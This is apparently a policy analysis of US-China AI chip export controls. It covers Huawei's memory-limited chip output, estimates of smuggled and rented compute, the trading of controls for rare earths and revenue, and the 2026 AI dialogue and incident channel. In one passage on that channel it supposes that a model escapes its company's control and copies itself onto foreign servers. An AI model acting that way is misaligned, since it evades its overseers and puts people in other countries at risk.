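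Epoch AI made its estimate by adding up the memory Huawei could have obtained from each source and calculating how many chips that memory would support. In this model, about half of the 1.5 million chips use a slower type of memory that China can make. Another 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The remaining 510,000 depend on foreign HBM, most of it from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out this year, and the rest from smuggling.

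The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits China's AI chip production more immediately than the number of processors it can make. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, could process about 60,000 silicon wafers a month on its advanced production lines in 2026, and Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. HBM is much scarcer, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM.

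This gap comes from differences in both memory supply and computing per gigabyte of memory, and the second is becoming more important. Epoch AI calculates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as China's memory makers can supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a total lead of nearly 200 to 1 if Huawei gets no foreign memory. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage falls to 11 to 1 as Chinese production grows, but it gets nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its overall lead is still about 100 to 1.

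The gap is smaller by other measures. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Huawei also connects far more chips into a single system than Nvidia, which makes up for some of the individual chips' weakness. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

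### How much compute China can use

China's production is only part of its supply. Chinese companies also own smuggled chips and chips they bought legally before the rules tightened, and they rent more abroad. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the total at about 2.8 million H100e.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips, legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
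| Foreign chips, smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

That total equals about 14% of the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives a much lower figure, just over 5% at the end of 2025. The figures differ mostly because Epoch AI counts only chips that Chinese companies own, leaves out smuggled ones, and includes only Huawei among the Chinese manufacturers.

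ChinaTalk also estimated the total from demand, by asking how much compute Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. This estimate also came to 2.8 million H100e, but the agreement depends heavily on one uncertain assumption. In its demand-side article, ChinaTalk found a minimum need of only about 558,000 H100e, then assumed that Chinese companies use 20% of their chips' capacity on average. Assuming 40% would have halved the estimate to 1.4 million.

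Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two estimates, one from the export side and one from the Chinese side. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100e, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Its central guess was that investigators had found about a quarter of the trade, but it allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This gave 530,000 H100e. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell, which gave 700,000.

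Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the difference, though trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.

Renting is probably the largest source, and it was mostly legal until November 2026. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Each B200 provides about 2.5 H100e, so that one contract gave Tencent more compute than the first 20,000 H200s that reached the mainland. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. But the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance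 have trained their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres.

Estimates of the total vary widely. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set a lower bound of about 670,000 H100e by adding up reported deals. Her upper bound of 9 million counts all the chips that cloud companies could rent out after meeting the needs of the leading American labs. She thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of this range, which would be fairly close to ChinaTalk's figure.

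These figures all predate the November rule on remote access. Nvidia had already told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). If China rents over a third of its compute, as ChinaTalk's figures imply, that would explain why Beijing reacted so strongly to the rule. The US was threatening compute that Chinese companies already used, whereas Beijing itself was holding back the H200s.

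### How far behind Chinese models are

Both governments value compute mainly for the models it produces, and the gap between their models looks much smaller. McGuire put China eight months behind the US in May 2026. In September, a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By late November, the estimate in Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was up to nine months.

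Chinese state media prefer to measure the gap in performance. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%, the smallest on record. That is close to the 2.7% that the Fudan researchers take from Stanford University's AI Index. The index used Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Models can score similarly on a test like this and still differ a lot on harder work. When the US and British governments tested the cyberattack skills of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The cyber result is more relevant to talks about extreme risks.

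The lag is only four to nine months, even though Huawei makes less than 4% of Nvidia's compute, partly because Chinese labs also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips. They can also concentrate the compute they have on training. ChinaTalk's demand estimate assumes a training cluster of about 128,000 H100e, less than a quarter of the minimum it estimates China needs, with the rest serving users. A shortage of compute may therefore make services slower or more expensive, or limit experiments, before it affects the quality of the best model.

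Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that much of China's apparent progress comes from distilling American models. The committee wants tougher measures against China, and it is hard to tell how much of a model's skill came from distillation. But if the committee is even partly right, the lag between Chinese and American models is a poor measure of how much the chip controls slow China down, because Chinese labs could stay a few months behind as long as they had a leader to copy.

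### A worked example

Each H200 counts as one H100e. If Beijing admitted all 600,000 H200s now in Hong Kong, they would therefore add 600,000 H100e, compared with about 880,000 H100e from Huawei's whole output for 2026.

600,000 ÷ 880,000 ≈ 68%

That would be like adding eight months of Huawei's production at once. The next table repeats the calculation for the other quantities that officials and reporters have mentioned.

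| H200s | Where the number comes from | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent by August | 2% |
| 200,000 | Upper end of Beijing's reported approvals | 23% |
| 600,000 | Stock in Hong Kong | 68% |
| 750,000 | Ten US licences for 75,000 chips each | 85% |

Using only memory made in China, Huawei could make about 990,000 chips in 2026. Each would have about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, so together they would equal about 500,000 H100e. The Hong Kong stock alone is larger than that, but it is less than 3% of what Nvidia will produce this year, so it would do much more for China's supply than for China's position relative to the US.

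A chipmaking tool is harder to value because it keeps producing. All of China's capacity for chips at the 7- and 14-nanometre generations depends on ASML's DUV machines, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview. One modern immersion machine can process 295 wafers an hour. If it runs 90% of the time, and each wafer passes through it 34 times, as a 7-nanometre design may require, then:

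295 wafers an hour × 7,884 hours ≈ 2.3 million passes a year

2.3 million passes ÷ 34 per wafer ≈ 68,000 finished wafers a year

A standard wafer has room for about 143 processors of the size used in Huawei's newest AI chip. At a defect rate that Epoch AI uses as an illustration, about 35% of them would work, leaving 50 good processors. Each chip contains two, so the wafer would yield 25 chips, or about 12.8 H100e.

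68,000 wafers × 12.8 H100e ≈ 870,000 H100e a year

So in theory, one machine could print the processors for about as much compute as Huawei will produce in 2026. This is close to an upper limit. Real machines seldom reach their rated speed, the share of chips that work is a guess, and a lithography machine needs a factory around it. But even at half that rate, one machine would match the 600,000 H200s in less than a year and a half, and such machines can last a decade or more.

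ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines are more valuable still, because they can print denser and more efficient chips. Patel estimates that three and a half of them, costing about $1.2 billion together, can supply the chips for a gigawatt of new data centres every year. One machine could therefore supply chips for almost 0.3 gigawatts a year, which is enough power for about 200,000 H100s if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. Newer chips do considerably more with the same electricity.

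In 2026, though, another DUV machine might add almost nothing to China's supply of AI chips, because SMIC can already make more processors than Huawei has memory for. Imported memory would help immediately. Huawei's best chip can use four stacks of HBM, so a million imported stacks would let Huawei finish up to 250,000 more chips, or about 125,000 H100e. If Chinese memory production grows as fast as Epoch AI expects, imported memory will become less valuable over the next few years, and better chipmaking tools will become more valuable.

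## Have the controls been traded for anything else?

Before the 2024 Geneva meeting, American officials said their technology policies were not open to negotiation. About a year later the Trump administration was negotiating some of them, in trade talks rather than talks on AI. In July 2025 it dropped new curbs on chip-design software and promised Nvidia licences to sell the H20 to China again. In November it suspended a rule that extended the Entity List to subsidiaries, and in December it announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

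Trump had made a similar concession in his first term. During trade talks in 2018, he lifted a ban on sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE at Xi's personal request, according to *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, a Bloomberg report published by TTNews. The bargaining in 2025 went much further, mainly because China had found strong leverage of its own.

### What rare earths changed

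Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in phones, weapons and electric vehicles, often as powerful magnets. China produces over 90% of the world's processed rare earths and rare-earth magnets, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals. The resulting supply disruptions threatened factory production in the US and Europe (Ganglani 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*).

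Since 2022, Washington had controlled chips that China could not easily get elsewhere and decided who could have them. China was now doing much the same to American manufacturers with rare earths. Beijing had long wanted to discuss export controls in trade talks. According to TTNews, Washington became willing to discuss them because it depended on Chinese rare earths.

In October 2025, China extended its controls to more metals, processing equipment and technical know-how, and claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or technology. This claim resembles the American foreign direct product rule, which BIS uses to control chips made in Taiwan. The new rules specifically restricted military, semiconductor and AI uses, so China could also have disrupted production of the chips the US was withholding.

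The US can't quickly escape this pressure. New mines and refineries take a long time to build, and much of the expertise is in China, as CSIS's *London Calling* points out.

### Design software for magnets

The two governments agreed to lower their tariffs at trade talks in Geneva in May 2025, a year after the AI meeting there. Export controls were not part of those talks. American officials soon accused China of breaking a promise to release rare earths. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* attributes the delay to a BIS warning that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips would violate US export controls.

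Washington then sought leverage. In late May BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell chip-design software in China. Engineers use this software to lay out a chip's circuits, so the restriction could have slowed China's own chip designers. The Commerce Department also restricted exports of jet-engine parts, nuclear materials and ethane, a component of natural gas. People who spoke to Bloomberg said the department did some of this without informing other agencies that normally take part in such decisions.

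Officially, these were security measures. Cadence said the department's letter cited an "unacceptable risk" of military use. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television on 11 June that China had "pulled out their card of these rare earth magnets" and that the US had responded with a card of its own.

The two sides met in London on 9 and 10 June. On 27 June China's Ministry of Commerce said it would approve eligible applications to export controlled goods such as rare earths, provided the US lifted certain restrictions (Caixin Global, 2025). Washington withdrew the software curb in early July, about five weeks after imposing it, in effect returning to its mid-May rules in exchange for magnets.

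Two senior officials denied that AI chips were part of the bargain. On 11 June, a senator asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a report that the US might ease its chip controls to obtain rare earths. Bessent replied that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025). He said the administration had done the opposite by restricting the H20. But two days earlier, a senior administration official had said the US was willing to lift controls on certain chips in exchange for minerals.

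US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said on 12 June that the US had made no concessions on AI in London, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Trade Representative*. If he meant finished AI chips, this fits Bloomberg's account that the ban on high-end chips was not up for negotiation. It is less convincing as an answer to the full question, which also covered other semiconductors that China wanted. Greer said the US had used new curbs on ethane, aircraft parts and "other goods" to make the talks possible, and was preparing to change its recent measures. The "other goods" included software used to design AI chips and other chips.

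Some China hawks in Washington were relieved that the concessions were fairly small but worried about the precedent. Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official, was unsure whether these curbs mattered for security, but he objected that the US had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls". He expected China to keep pushing.

### The H20 comes back

The H20 concession followed within weeks. According to Nvidia (2025), the US had told the company on 9 April that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments as a result. On 14 July it announced that officials had assured it of licences. The Japan Times (2025) described looser controls on AI chips as one of China's biggest requests in recent years.

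This time Lutnick described the easing as a trade. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he told Reuters, as Malay Mail (2025) reported. According to the technology site Wccftech, he also said on CNBC that the US had held up sales of the chip and then, in the magnets deal, told the Chinese it would resume them. If Lutnick was right, Bessent's denial was either false when he made it or out of date within five weeks.

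Administration officials also began to say that they had always intended the H20 ban as a bargaining chip, which Rhodium Group notes they had never said before. The timing gives the claim some support, since the letter to Nvidia went out on the day Trump raised tariffs on China to 125%, five days after China announced its rare-earth licences. BIS also never followed the letter with a published rule, which made the ban easier to drop. But Bessent cited the ban in June as proof that the administration was not trading chips, which is odd if the ban was always meant for trading. He may have been protecting a negotiating position.

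The reversal had other reasons besides magnets. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump on 10 July, four days before the company's announcement. According to Fortune (2025), Lutnick argued that the US should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". He also dismissed the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip. If the government believed this, it might have allowed the sales without getting magnets in return.

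China didn't publicly confirm a trade either. When reporters asked about the H20, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson repeated the usual objection to American attempts to "blockade and suppress China". Lutnick's department writes the controls, so his account deserves considerable weight, but he also had a reason to present the decision as a good deal, because members of both parties in Congress had immediately objected to it. Allowing H20 sales was probably part of what the US gave China in return for the magnets, though Trump may already have been willing to allow them.

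In August the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in exchange for 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service. In an interview described by Fortune (2025), Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that the government might extend to other industries.

### The Affiliates Rule

On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's licence requirements to any company at least 50% owned by companies on the list. The rule added listed companies' stakes together, so two stakes of 25% each were enough.

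China announced its expanded rare-earth controls nine days later. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to pause both measures for a year. The US also halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over the fentanyl trade. China agreed to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, buy American soybeans again, and suspend its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US.

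Both governments made this exchange public, but in separate summaries rather than a joint text, so it is hard to say exactly which concession was traded for which. The dates suggest that the pauses on the Affiliates Rule and the October rare-earth controls were traded for each other. When those pauses were about to expire in November 2026, BIS extended its pause to 10 January 2027, and China chose the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban now runs until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

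The Bureau of Industry and Security's official notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), cites the legal power to delay the rule but gives no security reason for doing so. It doesn't explain why the rule could wait until January 2027 if it protected national security in September 2025, and the obvious explanation is the trade truce.

The Affiliates Rule is harder to dismiss than the design-software curb. BIS had been working on it for months, and Rhodium Group counted the draft among the measures meant to contain China's technology industry. Officials had debated how to time it to avoid upsetting the trade talks. Although they did not create the rule to trade it away, they gave it up for over a year. It also applied to listed companies' affiliates in every country, not only in China. Morrison Foerster writes that many people saw bargaining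 with China over the timetable of such a rule as a break with past practice.

China may have kept more than it gave up, because its April licensing system for seven rare earths was not clearly part of the pause. The White House said China would issue general licences amounting to "the de facto removal of controls", but the Chinese ministry's summary contained no such promise. Beijing could therefore still slow shipments of those metals while honouring the pause on its October rules.

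### The H200 and the government's share

The H200 was a bigger concession than the H20. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls the H200 Nvidia's second-best AI chip. On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after Busan, Trump announced that the US would allow its sale to China for a 25% fee. The January 2026 BIS rule then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

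The US collects the fee as a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country from Taiwan for their required laboratory tests. The tariff covers certain advanced chips intended for customers abroad, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

Legal problems with the earlier H20 arrangement probably influenced this design. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and the law behind the controls forbids BIS to charge for licences. The Congressional Research Service had raised both points about the 15% share. A tariff on chips entering the country at least looks like an import tax, even if the chips soon leave.

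Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If customs officials valued them at their sale price, the government's share would be:

$2.4 billion × 25% = $600 million

It is less clear what China gave. The same article describes a licensing agreement "negotiated by Washington and Beijing", and Trump's decision came soon after his meeting with Xi. But the American officials who defended the sales cited no Chinese concession. Trump said the sales would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen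 American technology.

The approval may have helped preserve the Busan truce, though the truce's terms do not mention it. On the public evidence, however, the US traded its largest easing of the controls for revenue and the hope of a commercial advantage. It had not first made sure that Beijing wanted the chips, and Beijing let in only a small share of them. By mid-November 2026 Nvidia had stopped the shipments, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say why.

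### Which controls were off the table

| Case | What the US eased | Age of the restriction | What the US received |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 2025 | Curbs on design software and other goods | About 5 weeks for the software | Rare-earth and magnet licences |
| H20, July 2025 | An effective ban on sales | About 3 months | Magnets, according to Lutnick; later 15% of proceeds |
| Busan, October 2025 | The Affiliates Rule, for a year | About 6 weeks | A one-year pause in new rare-earth controls, within a wider deal |
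| H200, December 2025 | The presumption of denial | Over 2 years | A 25% tariff |

In July 2025, Rhodium Group sought to explain the first cases by distinguishing "foundational" controls, meant to hold back China's chip industry, from "transactional" ones, which the US could use for bargaining. It classed controls on chipmaking tools as foundational and the curbs on design software as transactional, but was unsure where to put the H20.

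The distinction fits London, where the US gave up only restrictions it had just introduced. It fits the Affiliates Rule less well, because that rule was new but had a serious purpose. It doesn't fit the H200 if "foundational" includes the limits on powerful AI chips, which had covered the H200 for more than two years. The H200 was arguably never traded to China, since the known payment came from the sales themselves. But that hardly makes the control look less negotiable, because it suggests that Washington would relax one of its main restrictions for less than a Chinese concession.

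The newest chips have stayed off limits. Shortly after Busan, Morrison Foerster quoted Trump as saying that the US would "not let anybody have them". Nvidia's Blackwell chips are still too powerful to be sold to China under the January rule. But the limit has changed over time. China couldn't buy the H200 in June 2025, but six months later it was officially for sale, and by then Nvidia had a better chip. Rhodium Group had predicted this kind of "sliding scale", in which the US sells China better chips as Chinese manufacturers improve theirs. If Washington keeps to that approach, it may eventually allow Blackwell sales too.

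Chipmaking tools are the firmer exception. None of the four bargains eased the main controls on them, and in September 2025 BIS tightened the rules by withdrawing an exemption that let Samsung and SK Hynix equip their Chinese factories without individual licences. The administration wanted Chinese developers to depend on Nvidia, so it made sense to sell them chips while withholding tools that would help Huawei replace Nvidia. But a refusal to trade tools makes it harder to get something in return for easing the controls, because China may value tools it could use for years more than another shipment of chips.

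Counting only the rules that BIS relaxed may also understate what the US offered. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS reportedly held back new restrictions on China during the tariff talks. Such restraint is a concession that no published rule records. It also has limits, since the US introduced its remote access rule in November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, while the trade truce was still in force.

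The truce now depends partly on both countries' export controls. Scott Kennedy, a specialist on the Chinese economy at CSIS, told Ganglani that the focus of the dispute had shifted from tariffs to export controls. He thought the two governments might negotiate over an extension up to the January deadline.

### What China has paid with

In these bargains China traded minerals, farm purchases, tariff cuts and help against fentanyl. The US has not eased a chip control in return for a Chinese commitment on AI safety in any of the four cases. American manufacturers needed magnets urgently, and they could tell within weeks whether China was delivering them. A promise to test AI models or limit dangerous ones would not have met a comparable industry need, and its results would have been harder to see.

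China has not publicly linked the two subjects either. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and, separately, for more communication on trade, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). His reported remarks on AI risk did not mention chips.

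## How did the 2026 talks go with the controls excluded?

The 2026 talks led to an agreement on a regular AI dialogue, a promise to set up an incident channel, and a spoken understanding about military AI. American officials said the chip controls did not come up in Beijing in May, and they excluded the controls from the New York talks in September. In November the Commerce Department tightened the controls, and Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later.

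### Why Washington came back to the subject

The channel on AI that opened in Geneva ended with the change to the Trump administration, as did the State Department post that had helped to lead it, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Sullivan described his successors' approach to AI as "far more laissez-faire", but by May 2026 he thought that had "all changed in the past few weeks".

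The change followed the release of Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic that raised fears of AI-driven cyberattacks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports that the model alarmed both governments, and that officials quietly explored an emergency channel before Trump travelled to Beijing. On the Sunday before the summit, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication for AI like those in other fields.

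Each government had its own reason to worry. By most estimates, Chinese models were only months behind American ones, so Washington had to expect Chinese developers to match Mythos eventually, perhaps with a model anyone could download. Beijing could not inspect Mythos, and the US had few rules for AI companies. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side had asked whether the US regulated its most advanced models enough. He thought both governments wanted to be able to manage a crisis that crossed borders.

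### Beijing, May: an agreement to talk

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May. Afterwards US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Bloomberg TV that "we did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026). He had just said that the subject was "not a major topic", so it could still have come up briefly. He was also speaking only about the leaders' meeting, and officials may have discussed chips elsewhere during the visit. Greer said that it was now China's decision whether to buy the H200, which Washington had already licensed.

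China announced the new dialogue five days later. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). His statement gave no date, agenda or list of participants.

Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, is more negative about the same summit, saying that the leaders discussed working together on safety standards but signed nothing. Both accounts can be right, because the governments agreed only to talk about AI.

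Beijing also had reasons to keep the meeting calm. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that Xi wanted to extend the trade truce, gain time, and prevent new American tariffs and export controls. Complaining about the existing chip controls would not obviously have helped him achieve these goals.

The dialogue then took four months to begin. In July, Reuters reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side at talks planned for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, expected the two sides to agree at most on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier (most advanced) AI model. MacCarthy and Schonander listed other unsettled matters, including open-source models, China's access to American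 models, and how the dialogue would relate to the chip controls.

### New York, September: the alert proposal

Four days before the New York talks, Bessent said the US was open to discussing "shared risks" and wanted to avoid a split between the two countries' AI systems. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) also quotes him as expecting to cover both open-weight and closed models. But neither government was looking for an agreement to slow AI development. The administration had rejected calls from American AI companies for a slowdown, arguing that the US was in a race with China. China's Foreign Ministry had dismissed the same calls that week and warned against "fear-mongering".

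On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Lower-ranking officials continued the talks on Monday. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent presented this as a way to communicate rather than as a treaty, and said the two leading AI powers needed to move from "opaque to more transparency".

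Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. That answered one of MacCarthy and Schonander's questions, at least for the American side. Stanciuc calls the controls the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen, though by then China was objecting mainly to new restrictions.

Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. They also wanted AI companies in both countries to share information about threats. Neither government has announced an agreement on sharing this information.

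China did not publicly respond to the alert proposal. Its official account, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the talks as economic and trade consultations and mentioned AI in a single sentence at the end, without details. Li called the talks "not bad". The two sides agreed to meet again about AI but did not say when or where.

Unlike in Geneva, the people discussing AI incidents were the countries' chief trade negotiators, who were also negotiating over tariffs and rare earths. They faced a deadline of 10 November, when both the tariff truce and China's pause on its wider rare-earth controls were due to end. The US had declared the chip controls off the agenda for the AI talks, but the same four people could have discussed both subjects in the same room.

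### Washington, September: two matching texts

China stayed silent for less than a week. Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published a list of results. The Chinese list appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists.

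| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The forum | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The passages are so alike that officials must have agreed on most of the wording. That makes the incident channel better documented than anything the two governments said about AI in Geneva. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses the term "AI" throughout, so any agreement that only one government reports warrants caution.

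The shared wording leaves out most of the details that would make the channel useful. For example, neither text specifies whether it would count as an "incident" if an American company lost control of a model and the model copied itself onto servers in China. They also don't specify whether Washington would have to report it, how quickly, or which office in Beijing would receive the report. Bessent's proposal had at least set a threshold, the national security event, but neither text repeats it. The governments may have worked out these details privately, but if they haven't, each can decide for itself what to report.

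Such a channel could still help in a crisis. If a cyberattack run by an AI agent hit a Chinese bank from American servers, Chinese officials would want to know quickly whether the US government was behind it. A call from US officials would not prove that it wasn't, but it could give the Chinese side a reason to wait before retaliating. The call would help only if they believed it, and that would depend on whether earlier alerts had been honest.

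None of China's eight points mentions chips or chipmaking tools, but the fifth, on trade, extends the results of the October 2025 talks in Kuala Lumpur, including the pause on the Affiliates Rule. The governments therefore renewed a bargain over one export control at the same summit that created the AI dialogue. They did so under trade, and neither text makes the bargain or the dialogue depend on the other.

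The armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This could matter if AI contributed to a military accident, although the Chinese text does not connect the memorandum with AI.

### What Bessent wants from the dialogue

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

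Two rivals could plausibly discuss testing methods, because a government can describe, without handing over a model, how it checks whether that model would help someone attack a power grid. But detailed tests can reveal what a country's models can do, or show the other side which abilities to look for, so both may share only the safer parts. Bessent spoke of an expectation, and neither September text mentions testing.

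He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. More than six weeks after the summit, he still described the incident channel as something the governments had agreed to establish, and he gave no sign that anyone had used it.

He said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. Both September texts call the meeting due in November the "next exchange", which implies that the New York talks were the first. Neither government seems to have reported a separate session by the end of November. They may have counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as that session, held one privately, or missed the date.

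### New limits three days before Shenzhen

On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

The rule's limit of 12 million TPP per data centre is very low compared with what Chinese companies have been renting. Tencent's 2025 contract in Japan covered 15,000 B200s, each with about 2.5 times the computing power of an H200. At 15,832 TPP for each H200:

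15,000 × 2.5 × 15,832 ≈ 594 million TPP

594 million ÷ 12 million ≈ 50

A new contract of the same size, served from one data centre, would therefore be about fifty times the limit. Renting had probably been China's largest source of compute, so the limit hurt China much more than another refusal to sell it a particular chip would have. According to CSIS, Beijing had hoped in May to prevent this kind of new control.

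Both Chinese ministries that responded condemned the rule as contrary to what the two sides had agreed. Xi still went ahead with his summit with Trump despite this serious new chip control. He welcomed Trump at the airport, which Ng reports he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Xi was also hosting that week's Asia-Pacific summit and had strong reasons to avoid a public quarrel, so his courtesy doesn't show that Beijing had accepted the rule.

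The timing is harder to explain. The Commerce Department may have wanted to act before the summit produced a new promise of restraint, or it may simply have finished the rule that week. It was also under pressure at home, where a spying scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had drawn attention to chip sales. After the summit, Bessent defended the result, saying that remote access "has been curtailed" and that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). He credited Trump with a "very firm line" on this, but didn't say whether the leaders had discussed the new rule.

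### The understanding on military AI

The main AI result of the Shenzhen summit is known chiefly from an interview Bessent gave CNBC on 20 November, the day after the summit. He said Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip.

His descriptions of the agreement do not all mean the same thing. At one point he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. If a general ordered an attack and a drone chose its own targets during it, the drone would violate the first version because no human helped decide whom to hit, but it would satisfy the third because a human launched the operation. Whether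 it violated the second would depend on what counts as a major action.

"Involved" is also a weak word. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision, but may not control it in any useful sense. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons called for human control. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more kinds of weapon, but sets a weaker standard for all of them.

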